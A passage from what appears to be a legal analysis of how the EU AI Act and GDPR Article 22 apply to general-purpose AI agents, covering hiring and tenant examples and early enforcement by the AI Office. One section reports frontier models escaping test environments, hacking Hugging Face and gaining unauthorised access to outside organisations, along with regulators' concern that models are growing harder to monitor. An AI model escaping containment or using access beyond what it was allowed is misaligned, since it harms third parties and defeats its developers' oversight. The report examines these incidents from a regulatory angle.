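The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its hiring examples show roughly where the boundary lies. A system can organise CVs in a searchable database, check an applicant's bar membership against the official register, schedule interviews, or acknowledge applications by email without being high-risk. It can also write a job description from qualifications a recruiter supplies. But it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, or if it compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates.

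Ranking applicants does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. A score is a value judgement about an applicant, so producing one is neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one. Scoring is also likely to be profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A system with a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision. Under the draft, even a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

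BSA argues for a broader reading, under which a system that sorts applicants by whether they have the required experience would count as procedural, provided that a recruiter set the criteria and reviews the results. The argument has some force, since checking for five years' experience looks a lot like checking for bar membership. But somebody has to decide whether freelance work or a long parental leave counts towards the five years, and if the software decides, it is doing more than checking a register.

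BSA also wants to exclude tools that summarise documents, and the draft is less clear about these. A tool that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the rules, while one that produces competence profiles on which shortlisting depends falls inside. A summary falls between these cases. It contains no score, but if it omits an applicant's best qualification, the recruiter may never learn of it.

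These exemptions are probably of little use for a general-purpose agent. They depend on the tasks the provider intends the system to perform, and a product sold for all office work is not limited to scheduling interviews. A provider that does claim an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before marketing it. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. BSA has asked for a transition period in which honest mistakes would not count as circumvention.

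### How a customer becomes the provider

A customer can replace the vendor as the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

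The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus on AI clarified that this help involves technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The vendor does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

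A customer who types one instruction may not modify the system's purpose. "Modify" suggests something more lasting, such as configuring the agent for the personnel department and telling staff to use it for job applications. BSA more broadly counts any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer as a modification. The industry has an interest in this reading because it moves the duties to customers, but the narrow reading has a worse defect. If the vendor has excluded hiring and the customer's instruction is not a modification, no one has a provider's duties for the system that ranked the applicants. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

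### One instruction and four vendors

Suppose that in early 2028, after the duties for Annex III systems have begun, a manager at a furniture company tells the company's office agent to rank 300 CVs for a sales job and reject all but the best 20 applicants. The company subscribes to the agent and has not altered it. Ranking applicants is a use listed in Annex III, and no exemption applies. The remaining question is who is responsible for the system, which depends largely on what the vendor did before the manager gave the instruction.

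| The vendor's conduct | Provider of the high-risk system | The furniture company's role |
|---|---|---|
| Markets hiring uses | The vendor | Deployer |
| Markets "any task" without exclusions | The vendor, if paragraph 12 is right | Deployer |
| Excludes hiring and other high-risk uses consistently | The furniture company, if its use modifies the purpose | Provider and deployer |
| Excludes hiring in its terms but advertises it | The vendor | Deployer, possibly in breach of contract |

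A vendor that markets its agent for hiring has all the duties of a provider. According to the European Commission, these include risk management, logging, data governance, human oversight, instructions for use and registration. The furniture company would benefit most from being able to inspect the ranking and halt the agent before it sends the emails. The company must assign someone with the authority to do that and carry out a deployer's other duties, such as telling applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If the agent sends 280 rejections before anyone has looked at the ranking, the company will struggle to show that there was any human oversight, even if the product is faultless.

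The vendor of an "any task" agent has the same obligations under paragraph 12, but it can dispute the classification, and a court might agree with it. The furniture company would then become the provider under Article 25, and might learn this only after the rejections had been sent. The vendor would still have to cooperate, because it had never ruled out high-risk uses.

The company is in the worst position when the vendor has consistently excluded the use. It must document the system, assess its conformity with the act, and ensure that people can oversee a product whose code it can't change, yet the vendor doesn't have to hand over its documentation. Article 25 separately requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. That might give the company another argument, but a vendor that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign such an agreement. The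 company can't realistically comply, so its only safe course is not to give the instruction.

This is a sensible way to keep unsuitable agents out of hiring, but it depends on the customer knowing the rule, and a firm that recruits three people a year has probably never heard of Article 25. The exclusion also has to cover more than hiring, because on the Commission's reading, a vendor that ruled out recruitment but not credit scoring would still be selling a high-risk system.

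If a vendor's terms exclude use in hiring but it advertises that use elsewhere, the disclaimer fails and the vendor remains the provider. The terms may still matter between the vendor and its customer, perhaps allowing the vendor to close the account or claim damages, even though the customer used the agent as advertised.

### The same agent at home

Suppose a parent uses the agent to rank 30 replies to an advertisement for a childminder. As a private user, the parent is not a deployer and has no duty to supervise the agent or tell the applicants about it. The vendor still has its duties, because the classification applies to the product. If the vendor marketed hiring uses, the parent's copy must have the same stop button as the furniture company's.

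If the vendor consistently excluded hiring, the applicants have almost no protection under the Act. Article 25 applies to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", and on a very literal reading the parent could be a provider as an "other third-party". It is hard to believe that lawmakers meant this, or that any authority would enforce it.

The childminder's protection therefore depends on whether a parent finds her through a platform or through their own agent. In one of the European Commission's examples, an online platform uses a high-risk tool to rank self-employed people for consumers who need help with various tasks. A parent's own agent is outside the hiring rules when it does the ranking, although the effect on the childminder is much the same. Job seekers' agents are outside these rules too. A tool that ranks vacancies for a candidate, or improves the candidate's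 CV, is not high-risk as long as only the candidate sees the results.

Agents outside the high-risk category are still subject to the act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation, and to transparency rules when they interact with people. The act imposes few other requirements on them. When the European Commission proposed the act, its officials estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all.

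### Who sets the purpose

There are two competing views of who decides what a general-purpose agent is for. The first is that the user decides, and so should carry the duties. DLA Piper starts from this view, then treats paragraph 12 as a complication. The second is that a vendor selling an agent for every purpose has chosen all the uses it didn't rule out.

The first argument for the user is that Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until a customer changes their purpose, so lawmakers must have expected such systems to exist. BSA argues that the draft would "effectively eliminate" this category. It adds that providers may be unable to see or control what customers do, and that a general-purpose product cannot meet the high-risk criteria when its provider puts it on the market, which is when the assessment takes place.

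The definition of intended purpose supports the opposite reading, since it refers to the provider's intentions and materials and doesn't mention the user's. BSA also overstates the effect of paragraph 12. A general-purpose system stays out of the high-risk category if its vendor properly excludes those uses, and Article 25 then applies as lawmakers intended. The vendor is also the only party that can build in a pause before the emails go out, so the furniture company couldn't carry out that duty if it were assigned it.

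A better objection to paragraph 12 is that it covers too much. The high-risk label applies to the whole product, so a company that used an unrestricted agent only to arrange meetings would apparently be the deployer of a high-risk system and would have to assign someone to oversee the agent's scheduling. Article 14 would reduce the burden on providers by letting them adjust oversight to the context, but the draft's general principles offer deployers no similar relief.

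The vendor's argument seems weaker under the wording of the act, at least for ordinary uses such as sorting job applications. It is less certain that paragraph 12 would improve oversight. A vendor can, with little effort, add exclusions to every page of its website, leaving the customer as the provider of a system the customer can't fix. Or it can sell a separate hiring edition with proper controls and block CV ranking in the ordinary one. The second response would help applicants. Vendors that want the recruitment market have a reason to choose it, because they can't advertise a product for hiring while excluding that use.

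Paragraph 12 concerns how providers describe their products, and the draft does not require an agent to refuse an excluded task. An agent that declines to rank applicants would make the exclusion far more credible than a sentence in the provider's terms. The Commission could encourage such refusals by treating technical limits as better evidence than written ones.

### Whether paragraph 12 will last

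The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026 and are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. BSA asked for changes to paragraphs 11, 12 and 90, and for examples of contractual limits that would be enough.

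The Commission seems not to have adopted the final guidelines by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the act's news up to 24 November and reported no adoption. The Commission was then still collecting views on a related template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out from December 2027. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Until they appear, paragraph 12 keeps its May wording, and the industry doesn't know whether its objections succeeded.

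A vendor planning for December 2027 therefore has to guess whether paragraph 12 will survive. Assuming that it will is the cautious choice, because exclusions are easy to remove later, while a product built without oversight features is slow to redesign.

### Usage policies

Vendors also restrict customers by contract, usually in a usage policy, which might forbid automated hiring decisions altogether or allow them only if a person reviews each one. Under the draft guidelines, the review clause is more dangerous for the vendor, though it seems more useful because it requires the customer to do something about the risk. By setting conditions for hiring, the vendor accepts it as a use, and the act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use. Under paragraphs 70 and 71, the vendor then can't use the human review to escape the high-risk category.

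A vendor with careful lawyers would therefore prefer the outright ban. Customers who ignored it would have no instructions for reviewing a ranking, and the vendor would owe them no help. The final guidelines could reduce this unfortunate incentive by making clear that a ban must be credible in practice.

A contract generally can't move the legal duties either. Article 25 mentions contracts that allocate obligations differently only in the provision on customers who put their own name on a high-risk system. The provision on changing a system's purpose has no such wording, which suggests that lawmakers did not want private agreements to decide who the provider is in that case. BSA makes a more modest request, that contractual limits count in the classification. Paragraph 12 already covers part of this, because it includes terms of service and usage policies among the materials that authorities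 should consider.

Contracts can cover some cases that the act does not. A usage policy can apply today, before December 2027. It can cover tenant screening, which Annex III leaves out, and it can bind a parent who is choosing a childminder. A vendor can also suspend an account much faster than a regulator can finish an investigation. But the vendor must first notice the breach, which BSA suggests is often difficult, and then act against a paying customer. The rejected applicant is not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

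## The EU's rules for the models underneath agents

An agent outside the high-risk category still runs on a language model, and the AI Act has a separate chapter for such models. That chapter places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever people do with the products built on it. The company that trained the model inside a flat-hunting agent has the same obligations whether the user wants to rent a flat, screen tenants or choose a childminder.

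This chapter has kept closer to its original timetable than the high-risk rules. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The provider of the model inside an agent may therefore already have to answer the Commission's questions, even though the agent's own provider has no duty to build in a stop button before December 2027.

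### Why the Commission thinks its definitions cover agents

The act doesn't define an agent. The European Commission considers this unnecessary because, in its view, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The definition of an AI system supports this view fairly well. It includes software "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent that books viewings and pays deposits fits that description.

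The second definition leaves a small gap because some products called agents may not contain a general-purpose model. These will mostly be narrow tools, since an agent that can take on any office task needs a model with a similar range.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has sought outside technical help with evaluating their safety and security. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, was still discussing whether to address agents. The definitions settle which rules apply to agents, but the Commission has barely begun to consider whether those rules suit them.

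### When a model poses systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some transparency and copyright duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. These may help a novelist find out whether a company used her books, but they don't help anyone supervise an agent. The duties to assess and reduce risk apply only to models with systemic risk. The act's scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise on enforcement, is working on the kinds of harm these models could cause, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

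The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold, which the Commission can adjust. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A fairly small model could therefore qualify if it were unusually good at operating software on its own for hours.

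This criterion is sensible, but it applies to the model, and much of an agent's autonomy comes from the software around the model. A model that only produces text in a chat window can spend money once a developer connects it to a payment page. The developer may be a different company with no duties under the model chapter, and the model's provider may not know about the connection.

The system also depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. In November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things such as computing power and test results. They seem right to worry, because a company that understates either may avoid the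 scrutiny that would expose it.

### What the Code of Practice requires inside the company

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how providers can meet these legally binding duties. The European Commission lists seven passages in the Code's Safety and Security chapter that concern autonomous capabilities or agentic use, one in a measure on mitigating risk and the others in appendices. It describes them as considerations within the provider's management of systemic risk. A provider whose model can plan and use tools for hours should therefore treat that ability as a possible source of danger, much as it would treat skill at hacking. These passages do not amount to a rule that an agent must ask before it takes an action such as paying a deposit.

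The Code is more specific about people. Its Commitment 8 covers who at the provider is responsible for managing systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets it in detail. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and allocate four responsibilities:

- risk oversight;
- risk ownership;
- risk support and monitoring;
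- risk assurance.

In ordinary corporate usage, the owner of a risk manages it day to day, and assurance is an independent check that this management works. The provider's Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its approach to systemic risk, must describe who holds each responsibility.

Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power may be the hardest to get, because testing an agent on week-long tasks requires the same machines that other teams need to build the next product. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This is much harder for an outsider to check than a budget. The Commission's analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and offers providers a checklist.

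Like the staffing duty in Article 26, Commitment 8 requires an organisation to choose responsible people and support them. But the person a furniture company assigns under Article 26 can look at a ranking of 300 applicants and stop the rejections. A risk owner at an AI company, who is responsible for a model that may run inside thousands of products, will never see that ranking. The Code gives the furniture company no power to halt the agent and the applicants no right to have a person review the result.

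Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Under the model chapter, those humans are the company's staff and the regulator's officials. Some US state laws on frontier developers take a similar approach.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model chapter, can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes how a case can escalate. The Commission first sends a request for information. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another, then fine it for failing to answer. It can also evaluate the model or require specific measures, and as a last resort fine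 the company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), gives a maximum of 7%, but this appears to be wrong for these duties.

The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which a Commission spokesman said on 11 September it could do in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

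The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can draw on the 60-member scientific panel, whose role is advisory. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators of these models should be. Even with such help, 36 people is very few for checking the claims of companies that release new models every few months. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

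The unit faced its first challenge almost immediately. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 31 July, two days before the new powers began, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

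The Commission first used its powers in late August. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Dunya News reports that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies, but Euractiv's version is more plausible because Virkkunen later said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models.

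In the autumn, the European Commission requested information about the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to report every case of a model breaching containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

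That last question may matter most for oversight. A company's staff can supervise a model only as far as they can tell what it is doing, and the AI Office relies largely on what those staff can find out. If monitoring gets harder, supervision by both the company and the AI Office weakens.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after it gained its powers, the AI Office had asked a lot of questions but had not opened a formal case over the incidents. This isn't especially slow for a new regulator with a small staff, though a frontier company can release several models in the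 same time.

### Whether the act covers an escape from a test

The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the act's reach. Virkkunen told Reuters that the act covers a model's entire life cycle. Bloomberg's sources are closer to her position, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

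The purpose of the exemption favours the Commission. Lawmakers presumably wanted to keep regulators away from experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, and a model that breaks into another company's systems clearly does affect someone outside it. But a court asked to uphold a large fine will want stronger grounds than a likely purpose. If the text exempts the test, the company can reasonably argue that it breached no duty.

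The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on models already on the market. Stan reports that one of the escaped OpenAI models was the company's flagship. If OpenAI was selling that model in the EU at the time, it had a duty to assess the model's risks, and the escape would be evidence of how well it had done so. The Commission would then not need to regulate the experiment. Its questions about changes in risk assessment fit this approach, although they would be natural to ask in any case.

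The dispute matters for agents because a new model may first behave dangerously before any customer has it. At that stage, no deployer can assign a supervisor and no user can press a stop button, so only the developer's staff can intervene. If the exemption covers everything that happens in testing, EU law on AI would leave that supervision to the company's discretion.

### What the model rules leave out

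Suppose the flat-hunting agent misreads a weekly rent as a monthly one and pays a deposit on a flat its user can't afford. Even if the model's provider had assessed the model's autonomy, appointed a risk owner, given outside evaluators access and answered every letter from the AI Office, the user would have had a chance to stop the payment only if the agent's maker had chosen to provide one. The model chapter also gives a tenant nobody to appeal to if a landlord's agent rejects her because of a pet.

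Rules for models could help such people indirectly. A provider that monitors how customers use its model may notice that agents often misread rents or hide their failures, and can correct this in every product that uses the model, which no individual supervisor could do. But the duties concern systemic risk, and a lost deposit is far below that level, so a provider could comply fully without fixing the problem.

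The AI Office's strongest power, recalling a model, is also badly suited to ordinary mistakes, because a recall would presumably disable every agent that depends on the model, including those doing useful work in hospitals and small firms. The Office might order a recall after a serious escape, but could hardly do so because some agents had treated tenants unfairly. The model rules therefore fill part of the gap that high-risk classification leaves. They reach nearly any capable agent and give a regulator real power over its model, but they don't require a human to supervise the agent's individual actions.

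On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group proposed a different dividing line in a joint statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. In their view, lower-risk uses could move faster, but deployments that are high-risk, "highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse" need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and they warn against compromising existing legislation.

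The statement has no legal force, but its criterion suits agents better than either of the act's existing ones. Annex III depends on the purpose a provider sells a system for, and the model chapter depends on how dangerous the underlying model is. A test based on autonomy and reversibility would depend on what the agent is about to do, so it could require a person's approval for the deposit even though renting a flat isn't on any list. Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as hard to reverse, and whether that includes disclosing personal information as well as spending money.

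## Data protection law and the right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously enough. Whether the article applies depends on what a system does to a person, regardless of how its vendor described it. The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit tools do not apply until December 2027.

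### The elements of Article 22

The EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU, set out how the article works in a judgment usually called SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22 applies when three conditions hold together:

- there is a decision;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include profiling;
- it has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

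The GDPR does not define a decision, and the CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling someone's benefits clearly has a legal effect. Rejecting a job applicant usually doesn't, because the applicant had no right to the job, but it can still affect them significantly. Recital 71 gives recruiting without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples. If an agent declined a lunch invitation, the effect would be far too minor to qualify.

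Although lawmakers worded Article 22 of the GDPR as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody objects. A solely automated decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that lays down safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, face tighter limits.

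When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects the same minimum from any national law that authorises automated decisions. A human must therefore make the decision unless an exception applies, in which case the person has a right to human review instead.

The contract exception depends on the word "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities interpret it strictly in guidelines adopted in 2018, so automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well. They accept that volume can make automation necessary, and give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and may need software to produce a shortlist. A firm with 300 applications would find that argument much harder to make.

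The safeguards, like the prohibition, apply only to decisions made without real human involvement. If a company wrongly claims that an employee made a decision and the claim is accepted, a rejected applicant may have no right to human review under this article, even though no human really made the decision.

### Why its reach differs from the AI Act's

The duty under Article 22 falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A landlord who lets an agent reject prospective tenants is a controller, and losing a home is arguably a significant effect. The duty doesn't depend on Annex III of the AI Act, which omits tenant screening, or on whether the vendor advertised the agent for arranging meetings. The argument over who sets a general-purpose product's purpose hardly arises here, because the landlord set it by using the agent to choose tenants.

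The vendor usually has a smaller role. If it handles the data only on its customer's instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR, and Article 22 does not require it to build in a pause or a stop button. The landlord may therefore have a legal duty that the product makes hard to fulfil. The landlord can decline to use the product, and the maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, is a reason to consider doing so.

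Article 22 also does not cover much of what agents do. It protects people from decisions about them, so it offers little to a company whose agent deletes a database. Nor does it fit a flat-hunting agent that misreads the rent and pays a deposit, since a mistake in carrying out the user's task is hardly a decision about the user. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, which probably includes a parent's use of an agent to rank childminders.

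### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

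SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions, a defence that any vendor of advisory software would naturally raise. The CJEU rejected it, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. When a lender draws "strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

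The CJEU was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take a similar approach to work divided among several agents.

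The ruling also makes it less useful to have a person at the end of the process. A loan officer may read the file and sign the refusal, but that does not change how the agency produced the score. Similarly, an agent's ranking of candidates could be the decision even if a manager formally chooses whom to interview.

It is unclear how much lenders must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behaved. The Court did not have to say what would happen if lenders departed from the score in a fifth of cases, or in half. The test also makes a scoring company's legal position depend on its customers' habits, which it may not know. That is a real drawback, although a company that sells scores to banks should expect banks to use them.

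### The right to an explanation

People can contest a decision sensibly only if they know how the company reached it. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it.

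The person can demand an account of the procedure and principles applied to her data, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could use it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides what she may see, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). Under these rules, SCHUFA's blanket refusal to OQ would not be lawful.

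A conventional credit score is fairly easy to explain in this way, since someone can change the income figure and recalculate. An agent built on a language model is harder to explain. Its operator can rerun a ranking with one line of a CV altered, but the result may also vary between runs with identical CVs. The agent can produce a fluent reason for any ranking on request, but that reason may not describe what produced the ranking. The CJEU asked for the procedure and principles that were actually applied, so a reason generated afterwards seems inadequate unless the company has tested it.

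### Reviewers who only go through the motions

SCHUFA concerned a score that strongly influenced other people's decisions. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber said its own staff had decided to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, the drivers learned of the deactivations from a notice and lost a significant part of their income. They asked Uber for information about their data and about any automated decision-making.

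Uber replied that the decisions were not automated, because specialists on its risk team reviewed each case after software flagged suspicious patterns, and at least two of them had to agree. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that these reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. The appeal court also refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

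The court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and that nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. A reviewer who sees only the pattern the software flagged, and never hears the driver's side, has little basis for disagreeing, and adding a second such reviewer doesn't help much. The 2018 guidelines similarly require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* considers the ruling valuable because it gives specifics on what genuine involvement should include.

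Uber also had to substantiate its claim, which matters because the drivers could not have known what happened inside the risk team. A rule that made them prove the review was meaningless would have been nearly useless. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not fully complied with the order to provide information, which suggests that drivers may wait a long time for an explanation even after a clear win.

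The same appeal court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. The court treated the automated use of such profiles as decisions with significant effects, and took a similar view of how Uber's software matched drivers with passengers.

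These allocation rulings may be as important for agents as the one on deactivation. A single missed ride costs a driver little, but software that decides all day who gets which ride largely determines what the driver earns. An agent that assigns shifts or sales leads works the same way. It makes too many assignments for anyone to review each one, and none looks worth reviewing on its own. If the effects of all the assignments count together, the company needs either an exception or a person with real influence over how the agent allocates the work.

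The furniture company's agent ranks 300 CVs and emails 280 rejections. Under these rulings, the rejections are almost certainly solely automated decisions if nobody looks at them before the emails go out. With so few applications, the company would struggle to argue that this automation is necessary for a contract. The rejections would probably still be solely automated if a manager read only the top 20 CVs, because the agent's ranking alone would determine the outcome for everyone else.

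### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities began to address agents directly in early 2026. In January, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a forward-looking report on agentic AI in its emerging technology series. The report is not formal guidance. In it, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop or deploy agents, and that it expected agents to increase automated decision-making. Spain's authority followed in February with guidance that also leaves responsibility with the controller.

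The British regulator also worried that companies would define an agent's purpose too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and to use no more than those purposes require. A purpose such as "whatever the user asks for" is hardly specific enough to meet the first requirement. An agent given a whole mailbox to find a single invoice also has access to more data than the task needs.

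These principles apply even when Article 22 doesn't. Although sending the user's salary to every landlord involves no significant decision, the principles could restrict the flat-hunting agent from doing so if a company were responsible for it. But they limit what an agent may do with data and don't require that a person be able to stop it. The regulator also pointed out that an agent may involve a model developer, a software company, several tool providers and a customer, and that it can be hard to tell which of them is the controller. A person who wants human intervention would first have to find out which of them to ask.

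### The United Kingdom makes permission the default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now take significant decisions about people by solely automated means on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data.

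The act is stricter in one respect, because Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute roughly what the Amsterdam court had to work out for itself, so a British company can't avoid the safeguards by employing someone to click "approve". But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a broad definition would remove much of the protection.

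The government argued that the old rule was confusing and discouraged useful automation. This argument has some merit. A company that had no exception available could comply by adding a reviewer, but if the reviewer merely confirmed the software's output, the company spent money without improving any decision. An openly automated decision with a good appeal process may serve people better. Civil liberties groups objected that the change shifts the burden to the person affected, who has to notice the decision and challenge it.

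The objection is stronger when a decision is hard to reverse. A bank can correct a mistaken refusal of credit a week later with little harm done. If the furniture company were in Leeds, its agent could send the 280 rejections first and a person could review them on request, but by then someone else might have the job. CVs also often reveal a disability or a trade union role. A British employer therefore needs to know whether its agent relied on such details, which is difficult to establish with a language model.

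### The Commission's proposal to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the day it proposed delaying the AI Act, the European Commission also proposed a second Digital Omnibus, covering data protection and other digital rules. This proposal would reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may take them. The three exceptions would stay, but the contract exception would apply even if a person could have taken the decision instead.

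Supporters of the change regard it as a clarification. If "necessary" is read very strictly, the contract exception almost disappears, because a person could make nearly any decision given enough time. A lender can't offer loans in thirty seconds if a person has to be involved in each one. According to a draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package's general aims are to stimulate innovation and cut compliance costs while preserving the same level of data protection.

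Critics don't believe the level of protection would stay the same. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, argues that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

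AK Europa is right about the direction, but the Commission's version would be narrower than the British one because a company would still need one of the three exceptions. The change to "necessary" matters more than the change from a ban to a list. An employer could argue that ranking applicants is necessary for entering into a contract with one of them, and it would no longer count against the employer that a manager could have read all 300 CVs in a few days. For many such decisions, applicants would lose the protection of the decision duty but keep the review right.

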